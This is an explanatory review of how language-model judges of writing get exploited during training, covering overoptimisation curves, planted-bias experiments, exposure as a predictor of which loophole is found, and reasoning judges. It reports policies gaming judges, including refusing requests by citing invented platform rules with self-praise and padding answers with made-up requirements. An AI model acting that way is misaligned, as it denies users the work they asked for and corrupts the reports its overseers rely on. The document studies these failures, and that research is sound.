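Outside fiction, *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) tested a judge that saw only the text of research ideas. For each of 26 ideas, the judge compared the version that the original researchers went on to carry out with a quick, untested rewrite by a language model. It saw each pair in both orders, and a preference counted only if the two verdicts agreed. The judge preferred the untested rewrite in ten pairs. The paper's remedy is to let the judge look things up and record a claim as unsupported when it finds no match. A judge of fiction has nothing to look up, so the nearest equivalent would be to have it say in plain words what an image means, and give no credit for depth if it can't.

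The wording of the question seems to matter a great deal. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) offered small open models a choice between intact and scrambled text. When asked which text was more creative, a version of the chatbot Zephyr trained on example answers chose the scrambled one 87% of the time. It was following the answer format, since 99% of its probability went to the two letters it could choose from. The researchers think it took "creative" to mean "unusual", with no minimum standard of quality, which would favor scrambled text. Most of the other trained judges tended to pick whichever text stood in a particular position. These failures went away when the question was which text was "better".

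This may be the closest parallel to Heilig's experiment, but it is a loose one, because Zephyr is far weaker than GPT-5 and nobody has tried the same word swap on Heilig's variants. If a GPT model takes "literary quality" to mean something like distance from ordinary speech, the hash sentence deserves its high mark. But GPT-5 can flag murky writing when the task calls for it. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) had it mark examples of slop in news articles and web passages, one type of fault at a time. Most of its explanations cited factual errors, jargon or a lack of clarity, and Heilig's extreme variants are full of jargon and very unclear.

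Turning reasoning on did not help, perhaps because a model can use reasoning to build an interpretation as easily as to check one. In *What is Good?*, wrong verdicts came with longer reasoning than right ones, although hard cases could explain both the errors and the length. When researchers asked GPT-4 to rate statements that sound profound but mean nothing, it placed them above the middle of the scale, and asking for step-by-step reasoning made no statistically significant difference.

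### Taste learned from human raters

The third explanation puts the fault further back, in the people whose preferences the judge has learned: it likes ornate prose because they did.

Evidence that human readers share this preference is mixed. The *Literary Taste Test* shows readers associating elaborate language with literature. But people rated pseudo-profound statements below the middle of the scale, while GPT-4 rated them above it. GPT-4's ratings moved closer to the human ones after it saw some examples. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) reviews several experiments in which people preferred machine-made work. In one, readers liked a model's poems because they were more straightforward and accessible than the human ones. None of these findings suggests that ordinary raters like nonsense.

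A judge could have learned to reward ornate nonsense from human raters who never saw any. Suppose raters compare pairs of passages that all make sense, and usually prefer the more vivid one. The training data contain no case where vividness goes too far, so the simplest rule that fits is that more vivid prose is better. A judge that has learned this rule will also apply it to a nonsensical sentence about bleeding opera gods. In this case, the raters' taste is reasonable, and the judge errs by extending it beyond the kind of prose they rated.

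An experiment that varied the vocabulary and the sense separately could help to tell these explanations apart. The man in the rain would do as material:

| | Makes sense | Makes no sense |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The camera turned to follow him. | The rain turned to follow its Tuesday. |
| Ornate | The camera's red iris swivelled after him through the downpour. | The downpour's red iris haemorrhaged a liturgy of swivels. |

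If the judge relies on ornate words, the bottom row will score higher in both columns. If it doesn't check for sense, the two columns will score about the same. If it has copied its raters accurately, people like them will score the four sentences much as the judge does. Heilig's variants become more ornate and less sensible at the same time, so they show that a judge can be fooled without showing how.

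### Did OpenAI train GPT-5 to please other models?

Heilig's claim about GPT-5's training is true only if OpenAI used model judges to reward GPT-5's fiction, those judges favoured incoherent imagery, and GPT-5 produced more of it as a result. The rating experiment provides evidence about the second condition by testing how GPT models rate sentences that Heilig wrote. It contains no information about what OpenAI rewarded.

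The first condition is plausible because other developers, including Jia and colleagues at Alibaba, have trained writing models this way. The third is the hardest to check from outside OpenAI. Testing it would require copies of GPT-5 from before and after the relevant training, or two models trained the same way except for the judge.

Some evidence fits Heilig's account. Claude, a model from the rival company Anthropic, also rated GPT-5's prose as literature, and the judge in *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* preferred GPT-5's stories to GPT-4o's. A model trained to score well with one company's judges should also score well with other companies' judges, at least if they share the same weaknesses. But a model that learned its style from the same books and websites as the judges should score well with them too. The judge also preferred DeepSeek-R1 to DeepSeek-V3,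 so its preference isn't limited to GPT-5.

This kind of damage doesn't require a chatbot judge that writes verdicts. In the experiment by Baldo and colleagues, the policy that put "galactic" into nearly every story got its reward from a scalar model trained on human preferences. A similar reward model at OpenAI could have led GPT-5 to overdo its metaphors.

*Is the Judge Its Twin?* found that post-training made models' own stories more predictable but hardly changed how much they favoured predictable stories as judges. This is another reason for caution about inferring how a model writes from what it prefers as a judge. If its writing can change while its preferences stay nearly the same, a GPT model's preference for nonsense when judging doesn't explain why it writes nonsense.

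Heilig also warns that models increasingly judge each other's work during development, so one version could pass the effect on to the next. According to The Star, his tests found the effect in successive versions. That is consistent with his warning, but the effect would also persist if every version learned from similar data and nobody corrected it.

Henry Shevlin, a researcher at the University of Cambridge who was not involved in the work, told AFP that the effect could bypass a model's rational judgment, but doubted that people are very different. Shevlin was concerned about processes that few people oversee, such as academic journals that use language models to review submissions. An author who knew about the effect could tailor a submission to the model.

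The article includes no reply from OpenAI. After Heilig published details of a similar experiment in August 2025, he noticed that GPT began to call some of his test phrases a "literary experiment". He took this as a sign that someone at OpenAI had seen the work and adjusted the model. The model could also have found the published phrases in its training data or through a web search. Either way, it may now recognise those phrases without being any better at spotting nonsense, so repeating the test on a later model will require new phrases.

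## How does a model find a judge's weakness during training?

A judge that overrates ornate nonsense harms training only if the policy happens to write some and gets rewarded for it. Researchers have measured how far training can go before a rising score stops reflecting better answers, and which of a judge's errors a policy learns to exploit first. These experiments used general instructions, health questions, mathematics or code, so applying their results to fiction requires some inference.

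### Why more training can make the answers worse

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed to measure true quality thousands of times, so they used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then used the smaller models to reward a policy during training. They did not use the gold model's score as a reward, so it could serve as the measure of the answers' true quality.

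The proxy reward kept rising throughout. The gold score rose with it at first, reached a peak and then fell. Gao and colleagues call this overoptimisation, and they found that a simple formula fits the gold score:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}})}$$

*R* is the gain in gold score, and *d* is the distance of the policy π from the starting model, taken as the square root of the KL divergence. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. A large α means that the answers improve quickly, and a large β means that the improvement soon runs out. Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. The whole gain has gone by $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times as far out. Taking α = 1 and β = 0.5 for easy arithmetic gives:

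| Distance from the starting model | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 0.98 |
| 7.4 | 0 |
| 10 | −1.51 |

A developer who sees only the proxy reward gets no warning at 2.7. Without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so *d* grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, and the table can be read as a rough timeline.

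Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. If the longer answer was the better one in every training pair, the reward model keeps rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Judges may reward ornate nonsense for the same reason.

A stronger KL penalty kept the policy closer to the starting model but didn't raise the gold score at any given distance. The effect was like stopping the run early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their settings. A larger policy didn't overoptimise sooner, as gold scores for policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same distance.

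The curve also appears outside reinforcement learning. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the same formula to methods that train a policy directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model, and used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality.

More preference data moves the peak outwards, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, modelled training as choosing among answers whose true quality varies at random, with only a set of comparisons to go on. They proved that the gain in true quality can't exceed approximately

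$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(pM)\}}$$

where σ is the spread of quality among answers, *K* is the KL divergence that the policy may use up, *M* is the number of comparisons and *p* is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once *K* passes log(*pM*), moving further brings no more true gain and risks a loss. If *p* is 1, going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles the logarithm, from 9.2 to 18.4, and so raises the ceiling by only 41%. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, a curve of this shape explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

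These results apply to fiction with one large reservation. The gold model's labels were correct by definition, and Gao and colleagues point out that their set-up leaves out any gap between the labels and what people actually want. That gap may be the bigger problem for stories. Developers also can't tell from the curves which bad habit the policy will learn as the gold score falls.

### Planting a bias and waiting

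Wang and colleagues, who define reward hacking by the growth of the judge's bias, built an environment called CHERRL in which they choose the bias themselves. Two judges read each answer. One scores it against a rubric. The other only checks whether the answer shows a chosen habit, and sets *b* to 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

"Clean" means only that the score contains no planted bias. To check the clean judge, two of the researchers rescored by hand a set of answers from 24 points in training. Their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

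Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and used a larger Qwen model for both judges. They planted four habits, one per run: favoured words, a warm closing, self-praise and a fixed layout. They tested each habit on two sets of prompts, one for instruction following and one for health questions, for a total of eight runs. The favoured words were variants of "empower" in one set and a closing offer to "feel free" to ask more in the other.

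Wang and colleagues date the onset of hacking to the training step when two conditions both hold. The biased reward must exceed the clean score by a set average margin (0.08 to 0.12), and the habit must appear in a set share (15% to 30%) of the answers with near-perfect rewards. They tried 12 combinations of these thresholds and chose the step that came up most often.

| Planted habit | Training prompts | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
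|---|---|---|---|
| Warm closing | Health | 68 | 1.02 |
| Favoured phrase | Health | 91 | 0.91 |
| Favoured words | Instructions | 116 | 1.09 |
| Three-part layout | Instructions | 301 | 0.86 |
| Self-praise | Health | 460 | 0.57 |
| Self-praise | Instructions | 478 | 0.53 |

The other two runs, which paired a warm closing with instructions and a fixed layout with health questions, showed no hacking. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy hardly ever showed these habits in its answers, so training had little chance to reward them.

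The odds ratio measures how strongly a habit is associated with good answers. It is calculated from the first 60 steps, before any hacking, and an answer counts as good if its clean score is above 0.5. If a habit appeared in 20% of good answers and 10% of poor ones, the odds would be 0.25 and 0.11, and the ratio would be 2.25. Self-praise had ratios just over 0.5, so it was more common in poor answers than in good ones.

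Habits with high ratios tended to spread early. GRPO reinforces whole answers, so a habit that often appears in good answers becomes more common as the policy learns to answer well. A habit found mainly in poor answers becomes less common over the same period, and the planted bonus has to offset that decline before the habit can spread.

The pattern rests on six runs and doesn't always hold. When Wang and colleagues repeated two of the runs with a bonus of 0.3, the layout had a higher odds ratio than the favoured phrase (0.88 against 0.79) but caught on later, at step 316 rather than step 133. A bonus of 1.0 gave the same reversal. This may be because the two habits belong to different sets of prompts. An odds ratio also ignores how common a habit is, and training has few chances to reinforce a very rare habit, even one that appears only in good answers.

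After onset, every habit except the layout spread fast. The layout took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers, whatever the size of the bonus. When asked directly to produce each habit, Qwen3-4B succeeded in 66% of attempts for the layout and at least 95% for the others. This difficulty shouldn't slow the spread of stock phrases, which any language model can write.

Wang and colleagues then tested the finished policies on other benchmarks. On Arena-Hard, a language model compares pairs of answers to general requests. The "own task" column gives results on a separate benchmark for instruction following or health.

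| Trained on | Planted habit | Own task | Arena-Hard | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | None | 33.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Instructions | Favoured words | 27.3 | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
| Instructions | Three-part layout | 27.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Health | None | 47.4 | 10.6 | 4.1 |
| Health | Favoured phrase | 44.4 | 10.5 | 4.0 |
| Health | Self-praise | 36.1 | 8.5 | 3.3 |
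| Health | Warm closing | 43.2 | 10.7 | 4.0 |

All six policies that had learned a planted habit did worse at their own task than the policy trained without one. They also scored lower on WritingBench, though for two of the health policies the drop was only 0.1. On Arena-Hard, four of the six scored about the same or better, so a developer who tracked only that benchmark would have missed most of the damage. The policy that had learned to praise itself while training on instructions gained two points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Arena-Hard judge favors some of these habits. If so, it doesn't favor them consistently, because the health policy that had learned self-praise lost 2.1 points on the same benchmark.

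### Which error a policy exploits first

A real judge has many flaws that nobody planted. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which one a policy would exploit first. They used mathematics problems and a model judge that accepts or rejects the policy's answer by comparing it with the correct one. Such judges sometimes accept non-answers, such as stray symbols, bare claims to be right or messages addressed to the grader. Lyu and colleagues studied 14 types of non-answer.

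GRPO can reinforce a trick only when the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. Before training, therefore, they measured the policy's propensity, which is the share of its answers that use the trick, and the judge's false-positive rate, which is how often it accepts the trick as correct. The product, multiplied by the number of answers per training step, is the trick's exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = N \times \text{propensity} \times \text{false-positive rate}$$

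Suppose a policy writes 256 answers per step, as in these experiments. Habit A appears in 2% of them, and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, so it earns about 3.1 rewards per step (256 × 0.02 × 0.6). Habit B appears in only 1%, but the judge accepts it 90% of the time, so it earns about 2.3. We would expect the policy to exploit A first because A is rewarded more often, even though B would look like the worse flaw in a test of the judge alone.

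By itself, the policy, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, produced only 19 of these non-answers in 174,760 responses. The researchers therefore mixed examples into a short round of fine-tuning beforehand, at a rate of 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% for each type, and varied each type's rate across starting models. Because the rates were unrelated to what the judges would accept, a link between rate and hacking would be hard to explain as coincidence.

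The policy adopted at least one of the tricks in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 it first adopted the one with the highest exposure. That trick also had the highest false-positive rate in 6 of these runs and the highest propensity in 2. In 5 runs, it ranked highest on neither measure.

Lyu and colleagues then ran harder tests, recording their predictions before training. In six runs, they added only two tricks, chosen so that exposure predicted one would win and either propensity or the false-positive rate predicted the other. The prediction from exposure was correct in all six. In four more runs, they blocked one trick with a fixed rule, and exposure correctly predicted the winner in three, whether it was a replacement or the same trick as before.

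Exposure also helps predict when a trick takes hold. In the main runs, no trick that earned fewer than 1.92 rewards per step at the start took hold. Those that did had each collected between 234 and 804 rewarded answers by then, so a trick with twice the exposure needed about half as many steps. The formula that Lyu and colleagues fitted predicts that habit A would take hold at around step 89 and habit B, on its own, at around step 119. In the six two-trick runs, a trick took hold earlier, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step.

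A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of how hard it was to exploit. Of two related judges that scored the same policies, the more accurate one (97.9% against 93.3%) was easier to exploit. A trick worked on it in all three of its runs on hard problems, and on the other judge in one. Jia and colleagues' scalar reward model was likewise better than the model it was compared with at picking the preferred piece of writing, but worse as a training judge.

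### Why one trick can replace another

Exposure describes the starting policy, so it predicts only the first trick the model learns. If habit A has spread to nearly every answer and the judge accepts 60% of them, the average reward in a group is about 0.6, so answers with habit A do no better than average. If answers with habit B average 0.9 and the policy still writes them occasionally, GRPO will now favour habit B.

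Four of the two-trick runs closely matched this example, with one trick more common and the other more acceptable to the judge. In three of them, the more acceptable trick took hold 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300. In the fourth, the more acceptable trick had already dropped out of the policy's answers and never came back. A developer who removes the trick visible at step 50 may therefore find a different one by step 300.

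### Why hard prompts matter

Lyu and colleagues ran pairs of experiments that differed only in how difficult the problems were. In 7 of 12 pairs, the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse did not happen in any pair.

The reason lies in how GRPO compares answers. If the judge accepts a share *q* of the answers in a group, each accepted one gets an advantage of about

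$$\sqrt{\frac{1-q}{q}}$$

apart from a small correction for group size. The vulnerable judges accepted roughly 20% of early answers on hard problems and 64% on easy ones, which gives about 2 and 0.75. On an easy problem a trick competes with plenty of correct answers. On a hard one it may be the only answer in its group to earn anything, so each success counts about 2.6 times as much. Dr. GRPO, the variant that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, would narrow the difference to about two to one.

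Experiments with code also support this, but with exceptions. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) recorded 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes. It defined the onset of cheating as the first step at which at least half of the answers exploited a loophole. Policies that cheated more often before training did not always reach that point sooner. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem all affected the timing.

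This is compatible with exposure, because Lyu and colleagues kept the training settings fixed and compared tricks within a run. The number of answers is also part of exposure. Starting with easy problems tended to make cheating begin earlier. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems bunched together late in training, when correct answers are too rare to compete with cheating. They also built a simulator that predicts the median onset of cheating across a set of runs, with an average relative error of 11.3%, and used it to choose orderings that nearly doubled the time before cheating took over.

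One of their loopholes exposed the example tests to the policy. At first, most answers that passed only those tests were ordinary wrong programs. Programs that stored the expected outputs were much rarer but came to dominate, perhaps because they passed the example tests more reliably, much as habit B can overtake habit A.

### Applying the account to prose

None of these researchers measured exposure in fiction, so applying their results to stories is an inference. But the part of exposure that depends on the policy is easy to see in fiction, because a policy that writes stories produces its stock material all the time. In mathematics, Lyu and colleagues had to plant the tricks because the policy hardly ever produced them.

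Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from four current models, using prompts as plain as "Write a story". At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% and "Elias" in 26.5%. At those rates, a batch of 256 stories would contain about 131 with a lighthouse and 68 with an Elias. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, found similar repetition across 20 models and four languages. Two characters picked at random from the same model's stories shared a first name 7.3% of the time on average. All of these models had finished their training, and some of that training may have created these habits. But developers usually begin a writing run from a model that has already had some training of this kind.

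A common habit can spread even if the judge likes it only slightly. Suppose a judge gives a small bonus δ to stories with a lighthouse, that a share *p* of the drafts have one, and that all other differences average out. Drafts with a lighthouse then score (1 − *p*)δ above the group's mean, and drafts without one score *p*δ below it. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the push towards lighthouses is proportional to

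$$p\,(1-p)\,\delta$$

For a habit in 2% of drafts, this is about 0.02δ. For a habit in 51% of drafts, it is 0.25δ, nearly 13 times as much. Training doesn't have to wait long for the policy to produce the more common habit by chance, because half of the first batch already has it. The push fades only as *p* approaches 1, when there are almost no drafts without a lighthouse left to compare with the rest.

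The judge's half of exposure, δ, is unknown for lighthouses. If lighthouses don't affect judges' scores, δ is zero and training gives the model no reason to add more of them, however common they are. The word "galactic" in Baldo and colleagues' stories shows where a training run can end up, but not how often the word appeared at the start or how many points it added.

If the results from CHERRL carry over to fiction, they suggest that ornate imagery would become common early in training. Vivid detail often appears in good stories, so an improving policy will write more of it before it benefits from the judge's errors. During that period, the developer would see better stories along with more metaphors and would have little reason to worry about the metaphors. A compliment at the end of a story has no such link with quality, so it might take longer to become common.

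The effect of problem difficulty is harder to carry over from mathematics to creative writing. Stories are graded on a scale rather than marked right or wrong, so one trick will rarely be the only thing in a group of drafts that earns credit. The closest equivalent to a hard mathematics problem may be a request that most drafts handle dully. If one draft has a showy opening and the judge rewards it, that draft scores far above the rest.

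The developer of a writing model could test much of this before starting a run. Lyu and colleagues estimated propensity from 4,000 sample answers, about 5% of what one run produces. The developer could count suspect phrases in a similar sample, then have the training judge score some of the drafts with and without each phrase. Multiplying each phrase's frequency by the points it adds would rank the habits to watch. This works only for things an editor can cut cleanly, such as names and closing compliments. The developer would also have to repeat the test during training, because a phrase that ranks low at the start can still become dominant later.

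## Does a judge that reasons before scoring solve the problem?

A judge that reasons about a draft before scoring it might catch tricks it would otherwise miss. *UniCreative* (2026), a project on training creative writing models, says its judge's written reasoning makes reward hacking harder. *LM as RM* reports that training against a reasoning judge beat training against scalar reward models on several benchmarks. But reasoning didn't stop GPT models from overrating Heilig's nonsense.

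In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale trained policies against judges with and without reasoning. The reasoning judges were far better by the study's main measure, but the policies trained against them had reached their high scores by refusing to do the work.

### How the experiment worked

Like Gao and colleagues, Liu and colleagues used a large model's scores as the measure of true quality. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. It scored each answer from 0 to 9, under instructions to treat any answer written to trick the judge as very poor.

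They then fine-tuned smaller judges to imitate it on about 164,000 scored answers to general requests. These were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The non-reasoning judges learned to output only the score. The reasoning judges, limited to 8 billion parameters because of their cost, learned in two stages. They first learned to reproduce the gold judge's written reasoning along with its scores, a process called distillation. Reinforcement learning followed, with the reward

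$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s} - s)^2}{81}$$

where $\hat{s}$ is the small judge's score and *s* is the gold judge's. An error of one point costs about 0.01, and an error of nine points costs the whole reward. The second stage mainly fixed formatting. Before it, 5% to 10% of the judgements were malformed, and afterwards less than 1% were.

The three policies were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, all small chat models. Each trained with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps. The reward was the judge's expected score, so a judge that put 60% of its probability on 7 and 40% on 8 gave a reward of 7.4. Both the training judge and the gold judge scored the policies on 1,000 held-out requests during training.

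### Judges that only gave a score

Every policy trained against a non-reasoning judge eventually hacked it. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, while their gold scores rose and then fell, as is typical of overoptimisation. With larger judges, gold scores peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell even with the 14-billion-parameter judge.

Liu and colleagues tried two safeguards with that judge. They added a KL penalty to the Llama policy's training at four strengths, and the policy hacked the judge every time. They also had the gold judge write a rubric for each request. The smaller judge received these rubrics both while it learned to score and while it was used to train policies, but the policies still hacked it.

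A larger judge may limit the damage more in other settings. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained a policy with half a billion parameters on school mathematics. The judges were given its solutions but not the correct answers, and produced verdicts without reasoning.

| Judge size (parameters) | Wrong solutions accepted at the start | Accepted in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|
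| 1.5 billion | 45% | 99% |
| 3 billion | 27% | 86% |
| 7 billion | 16% | 47% |

The 7-billion-parameter judge still accepted about three times as many wrong solutions as it had at the start. These runs lasted at most 250 steps, so they can't show whether it would eventually have done as badly as the others.

### What the policies learned from reasoning judges

Policies trained against the reasoning judges with 4 and 8 billion parameters kept gaining gold score throughout training. The gains were slow until somewhere between steps 700 and 1,000, then became much faster. (With the smallest reasoning judge, at 1.7 billion parameters, gold scores still declined, though less than with its non-reasoning counterpart.)

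To find out why, Liu and colleagues read 100 answers from the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter judge. Each time, the policy cited a platform rule to refuse the request, signalled that the answer was over, and then added an assessment calling the refusal correct. It also made up a rule banning exactly what the user had asked for.

One user asked for an essay of at least 350 words on habits to change to become successful. The policy refused, citing an invented rule that banned essays, and specifically ones about habits. In its reasoning, the gold judge considered whether the answer was adversarial and decided it wasn't. It repeated the rule as if it were real, concluded that refusing was the right response and gave the answer a 9.

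This text contains only self-praise and none of the work it claims to praise. Liu and colleagues included the warning in the gold judge's instructions because they had already seen similar tricks in trial runs. They rewrote the instructions several times to target this trick, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

The example suggests why reasoning may not help against such a trick. Once the judge accepts the invented rule, it can reasonably conclude that the rule forbids the essay, so refusing is correct and the answer deserves a high score. More reasoning from the same false premise would only support the same verdict. To catch the trick, the judge would have to check the rule's source and find that it appeared only in the answer being scored.

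### Similar agreement, opposite results

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues measured how closely each judge agreed with the gold judge on 738 test examples. They used Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Judge | Training | Agreement | Policies' gold scores by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | Scores only | 87.82 | Low |
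| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | Scores only | 89.72 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning | Reinforcement learning only | 85.10 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning | Reinforcement learning only | 85.99 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning | Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 85.94 | High |
| 8B, reasoning | Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 89.34 | High |

A judge's agreement did not reliably predict how the gold judge scored the policies trained with it. The judge with the highest agreement produced policies that the gold judge scored poorly. The two 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges differed by less than a point in agreement, yet the gold judge gave their policies very different scores.

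Part of the reason is the size and content of the test. Suppose a policy writes one kind of deceptive answer once in 10,000 attempts. A test set of 738 attempts would probably contain none. A full training run involves at least 1.2 million answers, so the judge would score about 120 of them even if they never became more frequent, and GRPO would reinforce each one that scored well. The test answers also came from other models that had not been trained against these judges.

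Accuracy was also a poor predictor of which tricks a policy would exploit in the mathematics experiments by Lyu and colleagues. Ranking tricks from lowest to highest accuracy placed a trick that a policy later exploited above an unexploited one only 37.9% of the time, worse than guessing. Ranking them by exposure did so 97.4% of the time.

The amount of reasoning also mattered. Liu and colleagues trained versions of the 8-billion-parameter judge on shorter reasoning from gpt-oss-120b. Policies badly hacked the judge that used about 43 tokens of reasoning per verdict. Policies trained with the judge that used about 200 did better, but on average they didn't match those trained with the full version, which used about 980.

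Liu and colleagues conclude that access to the gold judge's reasoning was essential, and suggest that supervising a judge's reasoning may matter more than supervising its verdicts. A less encouraging explanation is that a small judge trained to reason like the gold judge, gpt-oss-120b, probably learns its weaknesses too, so a trick that works on the small judge should also work on the large one. A judge trained without that reasoning has more weaknesses that the gold judge doesn't share, so the gold judge can give low scores to answers that exploit them. Distillation would then raise gold scores without making the small judge any harder to fool. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the small judges were trained to imitate the same model that measured success.

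### A refusal near the top of a leaderboard

The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. Arena-Hard-V2, the current version of the benchmark used in the CHERRL experiments, has a creative writing section with 250 prompts, where GPT-4.1 judges each answer against one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. A second section has 500 hard prompts, mostly technical, and compares answers with those from o3-mini. The scores below are win rates adjusted for style, such as length and formatting.

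| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained with a pointwise reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.2% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 36.4% | 8.2% |

The policy that had learned to refuse scored 89.6% in creative writing. This put it behind o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, and level with DeepSeek-R1 within the margin of error. A much larger Llama model scored 36.4%. The style adjustment didn't help, because it raised the policy's score from 85.6% to 89.6%. A high rank on this leaderboard therefore doesn't show that a model writes well, or even that it writes what the user asked for.

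The ranking may still be informative about models that nobody has trained against a similar judge. But readers can't tell from the scores alone which models those are, and developers now commonly train with model judges.

The same policy did much worse on the hard prompts. One possible reason is that the benchmark's instructions require GPT-4.1 to write its own answer to a hard prompt before comparing the other two, which might make an unjustified refusal stand out. The instructions for creative writing don't include this step. But the opponents and prompts also differ, and nobody has tested this explanation.

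Having the judge write its own answer first did not protect against the other Llama policy, which Liu and colleagues trained with a judge that compared answers in pairs. This policy attempted the task but surrounded its answer with invented requirements that the answer met. In one case, a user asked for a program to take screenshots from a video. GPT-4.1 treated the invented requirements as the user's, followed them in its own answer, and marked down the rival answer for not meeting them. Before the style adjustment, this policy won 99.2% of its creative writing comparisons.

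Researchers still use the creative writing section of Arena-Hard-V2 to measure progress. *SPARD* (2026), a paper on balancing several rewards during training, uses it with GPT-4o as the judge. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team and two Chinese universities, warns that judges can reach correct verdicts for the wrong reasons. It reports that training judges on their reasons as well as their verdicts improved creative writing by 7% on Arena-Hard-V2. The gain may well be real, but the benchmark is weak evidence for it because a refusal can score near the top.

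### Does the result hold for fiction?

Liu and colleagues used general requests. A general-purpose judge has good reason to reward some refusals, because its instructions mention harmlessness and some requests should be refused. A judge that scored only the prose of stories might be less open to this trick, although the judge that Jia and colleagues used for creative writing also included harmlessness in its criteria.

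The transfer to Arena-Hard-V2 was also limited. The two Qwen policies didn't reach the same level there, which Liu and colleagues attribute to differences between the starting models. No people scored the answers in any of these comparisons. A refusal in place of an essay is easy to recognize without human scores, but other tricks are harder to spot. The 7-billion-parameter judge in Wang's experiments accepted a solution in which every step was correct except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. The equivalent in fiction might be a smooth story whose ending contradicts its middle.

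Reasoning before scoring can also hurt if a weak judge reasons incorrectly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, trained policies on medical and science questions and varied whether the judge wrote its critique before its verdict, after it or not at all. Giving the verdict before the critique produced the best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons, though often by small margins. They suggest that writing an inaccurate critique first can lead a weak judge to a wrong verdict.

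The closest follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), trained judges and policies on stories. Its gold judge, a model with 32 billion parameters, was fine-tuned to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes, and was right 79% of the time. Smaller judges learned from the gold judge's verdicts, some answering at once and others reasoning first. A policy wrote two stories for each prompt and learned to favour the one its judge chose.

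At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than the answer-only judges did. Yet policies trained with answer-only judges reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched pairs. Their lead averaged 126 Elo points across all eight pairs, equivalent to winning about two-thirds of comparisons on the usual Elo scale. Policies trained with reasoning judges also fell further after their peak, by an average of 130 points compared with 60. Even among reasoning judges, one with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy.

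This result is compatible with what Liu and colleagues found, though it looks like the opposite. The gold judge for the stories gave verdicts without reasoning, so the smaller judges had no reasoning to copy and learned theirs by reinforcement learning alone. Judges trained that way also failed in the earlier experiment. The gold judge reasoned in that experiment but not in the story one, and both times it favoured policies whose training judges worked as it did. Raychev and colleagues say a shared bias may explain part of the advantage. When they had a different, larger Qwen model compare stories from the two kinds of policy, it chose the answer-only side in 42 of 80 comparisons, close to an even split.

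A high gold rating also didn't mean that the stories were varied. In one of the seven pairs that the answer-only judge won, 94% of the stories the winning policy wrote at its peak began with the same line. A judge that is given two stories at a time can't detect this repetition.

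## How are overused phrases measured, and what do the measures miss?

A program that counts phrases across thousands of stories can find repetition that a judge misses when it reads one or two stories at a time. Researchers use these counts to find "slop", meaning words, phrases and constructions that models use far more often than human writers do. Many people also call any poor machine-written text slop, but counting detects repetition much better than it detects poor quality.

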